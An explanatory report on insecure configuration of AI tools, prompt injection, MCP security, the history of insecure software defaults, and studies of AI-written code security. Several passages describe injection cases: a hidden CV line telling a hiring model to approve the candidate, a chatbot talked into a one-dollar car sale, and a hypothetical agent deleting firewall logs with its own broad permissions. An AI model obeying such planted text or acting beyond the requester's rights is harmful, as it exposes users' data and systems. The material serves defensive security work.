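# Insecure Configuration of AI Tools and Manipulation of Generative AI Features in Applications

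## How AI tools and built-in generative features work, and which settings decide their security

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes after the text it has received. Companies offer these models as chatbots and also build them into other software, such as email programs that draft replies, code editors that write functions, and customer databases that answer questions in plain English. These built-in functions are called generative features. Some also act as agents, meaning the model can call tools and work through several steps on a user's behalf. A tool is any function the model may call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email.

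AI tools and built-in generative features have two recurring security problems. People install or build them with settings that let strangers in, for instance by leaving a server open to the Internet without a login. Outsiders also plant text in emails, documents and web pages, and this text redirects a feature that later reads it. In both cases, the settings determine how much the stranger or the redirected feature can reach.

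*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, divides an agent into a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part adds to the attack surface, the points where an outsider can send input to a system or take data from it.

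### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a furniture company asks the assistant in her email program to find out what the timber supplier wants and reply to him.

The program puts the user's sentence into the prompt, the text the model receives. Normally only the user can write this part, but if the service has no login, anyone who finds its address can write it too.

The model's input also includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that set the assistant's tone, rules and purpose. The developer writes these instructions or, where a company lets staff build their own agents, the employee who built the agent does. The prompt usually also includes descriptions of the available tools, supplied by whoever published the tools. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so attackers have a reason to target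 these descriptions.

Next the program searches the mailbox and copies the supplier's recent messages into the prompt. This step, called retrieval, fetches documents or messages so that the model can answer from them. The supplier and anyone else who knows the employee's email address can add text to the mailbox by sending a message. If the feature also searches shared folders or the web, the text it retrieves may also come from anyone who can edit those folders or publish a web page.

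The model then processes all of this as one text and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. Nobody changes the model itself at this stage, although its provider shaped it earlier through training. An agent with memory may add notes from past sessions, so a sentence it received last week can appear in today's prompt.

To send the answer, the model produces a tool call, a request that names a tool and supplies the values for it. Ordinary software carries out the request with the permissions of some account. The tool's result goes back into the prompt, which gives the tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool returns, another way to put text into the prompt. An agent may repeat this loop many times.

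Finally, the program shows the model's reply on the screen. Everyone who contributed to the prompt could influence that reply. The reply can also leak data. If the program loads images automatically, a web address in the reply can send part of the mailbox to whoever runs the server at that address, without the employee clicking on anything.

Many applications now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), the official description of the November 2025 version, divides the work between a host, which is the application in front of the user, and servers, which offer tools and data. The host keeps the full conversation, controls the connections and handles user consent. It runs a separate client, or connector, for each server, and a server should receive only the information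 it needs. These design principles hold only as far as the host enforces them.

An MCP server's security also depends on where it runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a local server runs as a subprocess of the host, inside the same trust boundary. A remote server is a network service and needs the same protections as any web application. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that a newer version of the MCP standard, dated 28 July 2026, shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, and that companies have 12 months to adapt.

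### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls it direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chat field, and indirect when the attacker hides them in content the model reads. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), mentions a direct case in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an indirect case involving a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and when the recruiter asks the system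 an ordinary question, the model follows that instruction.

Direct and indirect injection put different people at risk. Someone who types into a feature already has some access, so direct injection is useful to an attacker mainly where the feature can do more than that person can. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, regardless of the insider's permissions. With indirect injection, the attacker may have no account and uses the access of whoever opened the document. In either case, according to David C, the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the tools the model can call.

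### Eight settings

David C argues that designers should rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model and more on "deterministic" safeguards, which are limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model produces. Most of the settings below are such limits.

Two of these settings decide who can reach the feature. The network address is safe when the program answers only requests from the same machine or a private network, and unsafe when it answers the whole Internet. A server that anyone on the Internet can reach is called an exposed server, even if it asks for a login. The login is safe when all callers have to prove who they are before anything runs, and unsafe when having the link is enough. Microsoft security researchers list ten misconfigurations they see in Copilot Studio, the company's service for building agents without code. They report that logins are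 missing because someone switched the login off for a test, left it in its default state or thought it was optional. In their example, the builder of a help desk agent assumes that an internal tool doesn't need a login.

Another setting decides whose identity the feature acts under. The safe choice is the identity of the person asking, because the feature can then open only what that person can. Using maker credentials, the access rights of whoever built the agent, is unsafe because every user inherits those rights. When the feature works on an account at another service, it often gets permission through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act on their account at another without giving it the password. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want each agent to have its own identity and keys. This helps with tracing actions, but it does not prevent misuse if the agent's own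 rights are broad. A user with few rights can then get the agent to do what the user could not, a pattern that security engineers call the "confused deputy".

A feature should be able to read only the data its task needs, and a setting that lets it read everything the account can open is unsafe. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that sees everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to ensure that permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and to assess the risk.

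The tools an agent can use should be limited in a similar way. A safe tool list is short, and someone has approved it and still checks it. The list becomes unsafe when it simply includes whatever tools were on by default or were carried over when a builder copied another agent. Microsoft's researchers find MCP tools that stay active after the original need for them has ended.

A safe approval rule requires a person to confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, while an unsafe rule lets the model take them without confirmation. A related mistake is to check permissions only at start-up. ASD's ACSC and its partners use an invented case to show the combined effect of these choices. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the first day. An attacker takes over a tool in the agent's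 workflow that poses little risk on its own, and inherits the agent's rights, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The remaining two settings affect what can leak. Outgoing destinations are safe when the organisation fixes them in advance instead of letting the model pick the address at run time, which is unsafe. Any route by which a manipulated feature can send data out is an exfiltration channel. Microsoft's researchers single out email, where the model may choose both the recipient and the content. Keys, the secrets that programs use to log in to each other, are safe in a dedicated store that controls who can fetch them. If they are stored in clear text inside the agent's logic, anyone who can view the agent's definition may be able to copy them.

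### Misconfiguration, insecure default and bug

A misconfiguration is a setting that exposes a system even though the software works as designed. An insecure default is a setting that is unsafe as shipped. A software bug is an error in the code. An AI agent that requires no login can be the result of a misconfiguration if an employee turned the login off, or of an insecure default if the software shipped that way and nobody changed it.

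Security researchers distinguished settings from bugs well before generative AI. Scarfone and Mell (2008), at the US standards agency NIST, tried to adapt the usual severity score for software flaws to configuration settings and found that the two differed significantly. Mell and Scarfone (2010) then set out a separate scoring system for settings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners call a product "secure by default" when customers can use it safely out of the box with little or no configuration.

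A maker can fix a bug with one patch for everyone, but each organisation has to find and change its own misconfigured settings. The maker can correct an insecure default for new customers by changing a single value, but that may leave every existing installation unchanged.

A missing login, an open network address and a software bug can combine on one laptop. Suppose a developer runs a program that serves a language model to her other software. By default it requires no login, and it has a bug that lets any caller run commands on the machine. While the program accepts calls only from the same laptop, the bug is fairly minor, because a caller must already have software running there. Then, to let a colleague try the model, she changes the network address setting to one that accepts connections from the whole Internet. Now any stranger can run commands on her laptop, although the code has not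 changed. A login, a narrower address or a patch would each have prevented this.

*Never Trust User Inputs -- And AI Isn't an Exception*, a 2024 post by the security company Tenable, cites a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The flaw let outsiders run code if Ollama's interface was exposed, with no other special configuration needed. Tenable also found that most of the popular AI projects it examined had no login by default.

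Deployment mistakes and coding errors are sometimes hard to separate. Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server, intended for internal use, that gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records. The missing login received a CVE, a public identifier for one reported security flaw, even though the cause looks more like a deployment mistake than a coding error. CVE counts can therefore include deployment mistakes as well as bugs.

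### Who controls which setting

The maker of the product, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it share responsibility. Published frameworks divide it among more roles. ETSI separates developers, system operators, end-users and "data custodians", who control permissions on data, and CoSAI has eight roles. The three-way division mostly works for the eight settings, with the suppliers of the model, the platform and the application all counting as makers.

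| Setting | Maker of the product | Organisation that deploys it | Person who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Picks the address in the shipped version | Opens or blocks it with network rules | Can change it on a tool they install themselves |
| Login | Builds it and decides whether it starts switched on | Requires it and chooses who gets in | Protects their own account |
| Identity | Offers the options and picks the default | Allows or forbids maker credentials | Grants or refuses access to their accounts |
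| Readable data | Decides what the feature can connect to | Sets permissions on files and databases | Connects accounts and shares files |
| Tools | Supplies and describes them | Keeps the approved list | Switches them on within that list |
| Approval | Builds the confirmation step | Decides which actions need it | Accepts or refuses each request |
| Outgoing destinations | Decides whether replies can load outside images | Restricts email domains and web addresses | Checks the recipient where the program asks |
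| Keys | Provides a secure store | Requires its use and replaces old keys | Keeps keys out of prompts and agent logic |

Under Microsoft's guidance for customers, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it, but a provider may leave a control to the customer as a configuration option. Disputes are likely to start over these options, because the provider chose the default and the customer could have changed it.

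CoSAI tries to settle such disputes in advance by naming exactly one accountable party for each component. In its worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer chatbot. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating each customer's processes from those of other customers, and the application developer for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access, and its own incident procedures. The scheme helps decide who repairs what, but it leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts.

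It fits less well when an employee builds an agent. The employee is then both a user and a developer, a combination ETSI allows for, and may decide alone which login, identity and tools the agent uses. Microsoft's researchers report that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates such an agent.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

It takes measurement to learn how often people choose the unsafe values and how much harm follows, and each method of measuring has a fairly narrow reach. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which about 40% offered their tools without a login. That is good evidence on how many servers are open and much weaker evidence on what an intruder would gain: when the team looked at a random selection of the open ones, most were tests or demonstrations. The main kinds of evidence, with the question that each can answer, are these:

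- The record before generative AI: which unsafe settings did developers leave in place, and did safer defaults help?
- Experiments on AI-written code: do people who program with an assistant produce more security flaws, or fewer?
- Internet scans: how many servers can a stranger reach, and how many of those ask for a login?
- Honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors and attackers do: what do attackers try once they find an open server?
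- Audits: how common are unsafe settings inside organisations, where an outside scan cannot look?
- Demonstrated attacks: can an outsider manipulate a particular product, and by what route?
- Incident reports, leaked keys and breach surveys: what harm have people detected and disclosed?
- Tests of remedies: how much does a given fix reduce successful attacks, and how much useful work does it block?

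## Insecure defaults and developer mistakes before generative AI

Warnings about insecure AI tools draw on evidence that researchers gathered mostly in the 2010s, when they began to count unsafe choices across large collections of apps, code and servers. Some of these choices were in code that developers wrote or copied, and others were in the settings of products they used.

### Copied code

Programmers post questions and answers on the website Stack Overflow, often with short pieces of code that others can paste into their own programs. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, tried to measure how much insecure code reaches Android apps this way. They collected the site's Android posts up to March 2016 and kept the snippets that call security functions, such as encryption. Reviewers labelled 1,360 snippets by hand, and a classifier trained on those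 labels rated about 30% of the full set of 3,834 as insecure. The team then searched 1.3 million free apps from Google Play for code that closely matched the snippets.

The study found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. One insecure snippet appears in 180,388 apps, while all the others together appear in 43,941.

When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a component called a TrustManager decides whether to accept it. The snippet replaces the TrustManager with an empty one that accepts any certificate, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read the traffic.

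A match doesn't prove that anyone copied the code, because a developer who had never visited Stack Overflow could have written the same thing. Empty functions have no structure to compare, so the team matched this snippet by its functions' names. Nearly all the apps with insecure connection code also match snippets from questions, where people tend to post code that is giving them trouble. The study is good evidence that a very large number of apps skip the check, but weaker evidence of where their developers learned to do it.

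The next largest group of insecure snippets involves encryption with a secret key. A developer who specifies only the name of the AES cipher gets ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data to identical output and so leaves patterns visible. Fischer and colleagues suggest developers may not know about this default. The most common snippet in the group, which uses AES in this mode, appeared in 18,000 apps.

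Developers still copied snippets that other readers had warned about in the comments, and these snippets appeared in more apps than those without a security warning. The warnings probably didn't cause this. Insecure answers with warnings also had more views, about 16,500 on average compared with 10,000 for those without, so popular code seems to attract both more warnings and more copying.

*You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar et al., 2016) tested how developers' sources of information affect the security of their code. In a laboratory, 54 Android developers wrote security-related code using only Stack Overflow, only the official Android documentation, only books, or any source they chose. According to the University of Maryland, whose researchers took part, developers using Stack Overflow did worse on the security tasks than those using the official documentation. But the documentation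 group produced less working code, which helps explain why developers use Stack Overflow. Coding assistants were later trained on public code of this kind, and experiments with GitHub Copilot examined how often its suggestions were insecure.

### Keys published on GitHub

Developers sometimes publish secret keys along with their code. Anyone can read a public repository (the folder that holds a project) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) searched GitHub for these keys by monitoring new files for almost six months from October 2017 and scanning an April 2018 snapshot of about 3.4 million openly licensed repositories.

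The researchers found 201,642 different keys. In the snapshot, about 1.5% of repositories contained at least one match. After manually reviewing 240 keys, they estimated that 89% of the total were sensitive, meaning the owner had leaked them by accident and they posed a risk. The researchers never tried to use a key, so some may already have stopped working. They treat their total as a lower bound because they searched only for keys with a distinctive format and ignored passwords.

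Only about 6% of the leaked keys had been removed an hour after discovery, and 19% after 16 days. In a separate test, the team's search found a newly published string after a median of 20 seconds, so a developer who notices the mistake has little time to act. Removing the key from the current version isn't enough, because Git, which tracks changes to the code, keeps the old versions. None of the owners who removed a key during the monitoring had also rewritten that history. Only replacing the key at the service that issued it makes the leaked copy useless. This also applies to the AI service keys that people leak now.

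### Open databases, storage and portals

Early versions of MongoDB, a database program that many developers install themselves, accepted connections from any network address and required no login. A copy on a machine with a public address and no firewall was therefore open as soon as it started. *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of over 40,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone in early 2015. One open database leaked millions of Mexican voter records.

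The company changed the network default in two stages. Its official Linux packages accepted only local connections from version 2.6, released in 2014, and the rest of its downloads followed with version 3.6 in late 2017. Operators still had to turn on the login themselves. The 2015 count falls between the two changes, and a single count isn't enough to measure how much either helped.

Earlier work that Dietrich and colleagues review found that large campaigns in which researchers notify operators of such servers can significantly reduce the number of misconfigured systems. For Redis and memcached, two other data stores that operators had left open in very large numbers, the improvement was only temporary.

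By contrast, Amazon S3, a service for storing files online, made its storage areas, called buckets, private by default, but some customers made them public. In June 2017, a security researcher found that Deep Root Analytics, a data firm that worked for the Republican Party, had left information on about 198 million American voters in a public bucket. Amazon introduced a single setting to block public access in November 2018 and began turning it on for all new buckets in April 2023. The leak shows how much data one mistake can expose, but not what share of buckets was public before or after Amazon introduced the setting.

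The Power Apps case is the best documented of the three. Microsoft sells Power Apps as a way to build business applications with little code, and a portal is a public website built with it. *By Design* (2021), a report by the security company UpGuard, explains the fault. A portal shows lists of data from tables, and a developer could turn on a feed that let other programs fetch a list. Table permissions blocked public access by default, but lists did not apply them unless the developer ticked a separate box, which was unticked by default. A developer who turned on the feed and missed the box therefore made the data public.

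UpGuard found one such portal on 24 May 2021 and searched for others. It discovered more than a thousand open lists across a few hundred portals and notified 47 organisations about exposed personal information. The exposed data totalled 38 million records. The trucking company J.B. Hunt had exposed more than 250,000 numbers in the format of US Social Security numbers, and the state of Indiana had exposed data on about 750,000 people from its COVID-19 work. Microsoft itself had exposed 332,000 records of people on its global payroll.

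UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case after determining that the behaviour was "by design". That was accurate, and the documentation warned that the feed could be public. UpGuard agreed that the fault wasn't strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that Microsoft should handle it like one because the remedy was a change to the product. Microsoft then changed the default for newly created portals and released a tool for owners to check existing ones. SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021) dates the new default to August 2021.

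The 38 million figure counts records, and one person can appear in several lists. It includes every record a stranger could have read, whether or not anyone took it. In Indiana's case, Microsoft's logs showed that only UpGuard had accessed the data. Jercich's *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* reports Microsoft's defence that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way and that its main design tool already had strong privacy settings. Neither company gave the total number of portals, so the rate of exposure is unknown.

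There is little evidence on the effect of the change. UpGuard saw several lists on US government portals close between June and the end of July, after Microsoft had alerted its government customers, but this was before the new default. Microsoft's *Configuring table permissions* now describes access to these records as restricted automatically. In July 2026, Microsoft described a further step that moves the access check from the website into the data store. Both changes should make the old mistake harder to repeat, but they don't show how many old portals stayed open.

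### Careless people or unsafe products

After a 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the data of 143 million people, the company blamed one employee who had forgotten to install a patch. This fits the older and more intuitive explanation for such security failures, which is that developers and operators are careless or untrained.

*Developers are Not the Enemy!* (Green and Smith, 2016) argues against blaming developers for security mistakes. Researchers had by then spent more than a decade studying why ordinary users get security wrong, and had often traced the mistakes to tools that were too complicated and too easy to misuse. Green and Smith apply the same reasoning to developers, who are themselves users of programming interfaces and are often not security specialists. On this view, the remedy is to design interfaces and defaults so that the safe choice is the easiest.

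If carelessness or inexperience is the main cause of insecure configurations, mistakes should cluster among beginners, and warnings should help. If the product is the main cause, skilled organisations should make the same mistakes, and changing the product should work better than warnings.

The evidence on experience mostly favours Green and Smith. Meli and colleagues compared about 180,000 developers who had contributed to leaking repositories with 360,000 from a random sample, and found only small differences in how active they were on GitHub. Activity is a rough measure of experience and a poor measure of security training, so training may still help. One of the leaked keys belonged to a government website in western Europe, and the developer responsible claimed nearly ten years' experience. The Power Apps case also supports Green and Smith, since Microsoft's own staff made the mistake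 and several government bodies missed it in security reviews.

Warnings also did poorly. Google gives developers a file containing their login secrets and tells them clearly to keep it out of their code folders, yet Meli and colleagues found 2,155 of these files in their live search alone. When dozens of organisations miss the same box, or thousands of developers publish the same kind of file, a warning is not a sufficient safeguard, even if carelessness is to blame.

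Defaults alone don't explain every failure. S3 buckets started out private, and Android checks certificates unless a developer interferes, so in both cases people had to take extra steps to remove a protection. The broader version of Green and Smith's argument also explains this, because when a safe default blocks someone's work and is quick to turn off, the unsafe choice is still the easy one. An operator whom Dietrich and colleagues interviewed similarly said of new systems that "getting it working is usually more important" than learning what all the switches do.

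Controlled experiments are a better test because they change the product rather than the people using it. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), 256 Python developers attempted the same kinds of encryption task with different libraries. The simpler libraries prevented some insecure choices, but developers still struggled where the documentation was poor or a needed feature, such as safe key storage, was missing. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (2021), Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags reordered search results so that secure code examples ranked higher. Developers who used the altered search wrote more secure code without having to do anything differently.

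Dietrich and colleagues surveyed system operators and received 221 usable responses, mainly from Europe. When asked in general terms, 77% admitted to having misconfigured a system, and 89% did so when the survey listed specific mistakes. Among the causes they had come across, 79% named lack of knowledge, 77% named one person having sole responsibility, and 73% named insufficient quality checks. Reliance on defaults was the most common cause related to the systems themselves, although the six operators interviewed earlier had rarely mentioned it. The researchers suspect that people are embarrassed to admit relying on defaults.

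Respondents could name as many causes as they liked, so the percentages show how widespread a cause is, not how much damage it does. The 79% is therefore weaker support for the first explanation than it first appears. The causes also overlap. One operator, fairly fresh out of school, had exposed a hospital's internal systems through a badly configured firewall. He lacked knowledge, but his employer had put him in charge of the firewall with very little training and a manager who expected staff to work things out for themselves.

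On balance, the record supports Green and Smith on what to fix first. Almost everyone lacks knowledge of a new tool, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why some products leak so much more than others. The weak point in their case is that none of the three product histories includes a proper count of exposure before and after the default changed.

### Predictions for a new tool

The record suggests that if a new tool spreads quickly and ships open to the network without a login, scans will find thousands of open copies, including some at organisations with security teams. A paragraph in the documentation will probably make little difference. It probably won't matter much whether the users are programmers, which is relevant to services such as Copilot Studio.

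A safer default may not reach existing installations, so a scan soon after the change may show little improvement. If the safe setting interferes with a common task, such as letting a colleague connect, instructions for turning it off will probably circulate, and people will follow them. If the tool needs secret keys, some will end up in public code.

Open systems should also far outnumber known incidents. In the survey by Dietrich and colleagues, 89% of operators acknowledged a misconfiguration of their own, but only 31% said one of these had led to a security incident. Some of that gap is luck and some is probably poor detection, since operators who never noticed an intruder would have answered no.

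## Experiments on the security of code written with AI assistants, 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It was built on Codex, a family of language models that OpenAI had trained on public code. In its July 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI warned that the models could pick up "bad habits" from this code, some of which was known to be insecure.

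OpenAI tested whether its models would generate insecure encryption code. It used five prompts that called for encryption keys or the AES cipher, and generated about 30,000 samples from models of different sizes. It counted only two choices as clearly insecure: RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and AES in ECB mode. ECB mode leaks patterns in the data, and Fischer and colleagues had found it used as a default in thousands of Android apps. The models often made these insecure choices, and models ten times larger were not reliably better. OpenAI classed the fault as a security misconfiguration and advised users to treat generated code as untrusted until they had reviewed it.

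### One request and two answers

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The assistant might return this line:

```
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
```

The line builds a database command by joining pieces of text, and the single quote marks tell the database where the name starts and ends. If the name itself contains a quote mark, the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. A student called O'Brien will cause an error, and an attacker who chooses the "name" carefully may be able to read or change other records. This weakness is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. The secure version is no longer than the first:

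```
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the command and the values separately, so it never treats a name as an instruction. A developer who tries both lines with the name "Anna" will see the same result, so testing whether code works is a very limited way to check whether it is secure.

### The 40% figure

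In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (August 2021), the best-known warning about GitHub Copilot, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave the tool 89 unfinished programs and collected 1,689 completed ones, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

The team started from the non-profit MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. For 18 of them, the researchers wrote three short programs each, leaving every program unfinished at a point where an obvious completion could introduce the weakness. GitHub Copilot offered up to 25 completions per program. The researchers checked each completion for that one weakness with the scanning tool CodeQL, or by hand where the tool was inadequate. They did not check whether the code did what the programmer wanted.

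In this main set of 54 programs, 44% of the completions were vulnerable (50% in C and 38% in Python). The remaining programs were 17 variations on a single database task, with 37% of completions vulnerable, and 18 hardware designs, with 28% vulnerable.

The 40% is a share of completions at points where a mistake was likely, so it isn't a rate for ordinary code. Most code doesn't store passwords or build database commands, and Pearce and colleagues call their scenarios artificial. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another test, based on a standard set of general programming problems, in which GitHub Copilot produced certain weaknesses in only about 2% of cases, although a different tool checked the code. In the 2021 experiment, nobody gave the same unfinished programs to human programmers, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse.

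Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated 29 of the Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. They report that the vulnerable share fell from 36.54% to 27.25% in their abstract, but from 35.35% to 25.06% in their introduction, a drop of roughly a quarter in either case. Changes in method may explain some of the drop, because the team used a newer version of CodeQL and removed duplicates more strictly.

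The improvement was also uneven. In one scenario, where the program had to store a new user's password, 18 of 20 completions were vulnerable in 2021 and none of 10 in 2023. In another, where it had to read data in a text format called YAML, the number of vulnerable completions rose from 5 to 17 out of 22.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

A vulnerable suggestion does no harm if the programmer rejects or repairs it. Two experiments in 2022 compared people working with and without an AI assistant, and their results seem to conflict.

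Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed the work of 47 people, mostly university students. The researchers had randomly assigned 33 of them to a group with an assistant based on Codex. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. In four of the five tasks, people with the assistant were less likely to write secure code:

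| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, had mixed results.

These percentages come from a small sample, with only 14 people in the group without an assistant. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the database task, the request in the example above. In the text, 36% of answers written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it were open to SQL injection, but the results table gives 21% for the group without it. The two figures for that group differ by only two people, but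 if the higher one is correct, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The findings on confidence are more consistent. On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than people without it. Among those with the assistant, people who gave insecure answers tended to trust it more. In the folder task, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people who gave secure answers. One participant reported being very weak in JavaScript and having "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Very few participants mentioned security in their requests to the assistant.

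Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C over two weeks. Half of them had an assistant modelled on GitHub Copilot. Three researchers then read the submissions without knowing which group had written each one and recorded every security bug they found.

Their main result is that the assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the others. The researchers chose this 10% tolerance in advance, following a practice from medical trials, and did not measure a 10% increase. On average, the assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line. The main result was statistically significant for functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a runnable program (p = 0.04), and fell just short of significance for those that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

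The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues mostly set tasks that depend on picking a safe library or option, so an assistant that suggests a poor one can mislead somebody who would otherwise have read the documentation. The students worked in C, where programmers manage memory by hand, and the unassisted group already averaged about two severe bugs per compiling function. An assistant could hardly have made that much worse. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect in their own C task, which fits this explanation.

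The results also depend on how security is measured. Perry and colleagues counted people with secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line. The assisted students in Sandoval's study wrote more lines, which lowers the rate per line. They averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly more than the 2.09 for unassisted students. They also finished more functions, so their compiling code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290. A company that uses an assistant to write more software may therefore end up with more vulnerabilities even if the code is no worse.

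Differences between the participants explain less, since both experiments relied mainly on students, which also limits what either can show about professional developers. In July 2026, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reported an experiment in which 44 professionals completed security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. The assistant helped them produce working code, particularly on the more complex tasks. But nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, so that measure can't show whether the assistant made security worse. The researchers had told participants that they would assess security, but few participants considered it when using the assistant, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

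*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, suggests one reason. Engineers used to think about security while writing code, but with an assistant they tend to leave it for the review afterwards. The sample is small, but the finding matches a remark by a participant in Perry and colleagues' study, who planned to trust the AI for now and test the code later.

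### Working code and secure code

By 2025, many developers had moved from accepting single-line suggestions to "vibe coding", where they describe what the software should do and leave an agent to write it. Researchers now mostly test these agents with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The better benchmarks test function and security separately and count a task as a success only if the code passes both. Security tests alone would be misleading because a program that does nothing could pass them.

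BaxBench (2025) consists of 392 tasks, each to write the server side of a web application. Its graders check that the application works, then attack it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications. Models have since improved. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading closed models of October 2026 produced a working and secure application in 56% to 59% of tasks, while the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 40% to 52%.

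*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) presents a second benchmark, SusVibes, in which agents must add features to existing projects at places where human programmers once introduced a vulnerability. The benchmark has 186 tasks, all in Python, according to *SecureVibe* (2026). In *Beyond Passing Tests*, the leading models' pass rates on SusVibes were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for the functional tests than for the security tests.

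Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found even worse results in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 vulnerabilities, mostly from public CVE records, and removed the vulnerable code from each project. Agents then had to rewrite it in three separate tasks: filling in the missing function, writing the whole file, or rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the software should do and never mentioned security. Across the 450 tasks, the six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of cases, depending on the agent, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code, yet it wrote secure code in all three tasks for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

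In one of the failures, an agent tested its work thoroughly and still missed the problem. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, made its own tests, and found and fixed a bug with damaged files. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the standard YAML reader with its default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's safe option and passed. The flaw is of the same general kind as the one that had become more common in the 2023 replication, and it depends on both the library's insecure default and the agent's choice.

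In both SusVibes and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents repeated a large share of the mistakes that people had already made, and the usual functional tests didn't reveal them. A score of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of agent-written software is vulnerable, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases and gave each agent only one attempt. Neither benchmark shows that agents are worse than people. Every task comes from a real vulnerability, so the original human code would fail all the security tests.

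### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode, which sells software security products and so has an interest in the problem, has run the longest series of repeated tests. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes the first round, in which more than 100 models were given 80 tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models produced the insecure solution 45% of the time. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average security pass rate at 56%, almost unchanged from 55% a year earlier. Of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode also found almost no difference between large and small models, or between coding models and general ones.

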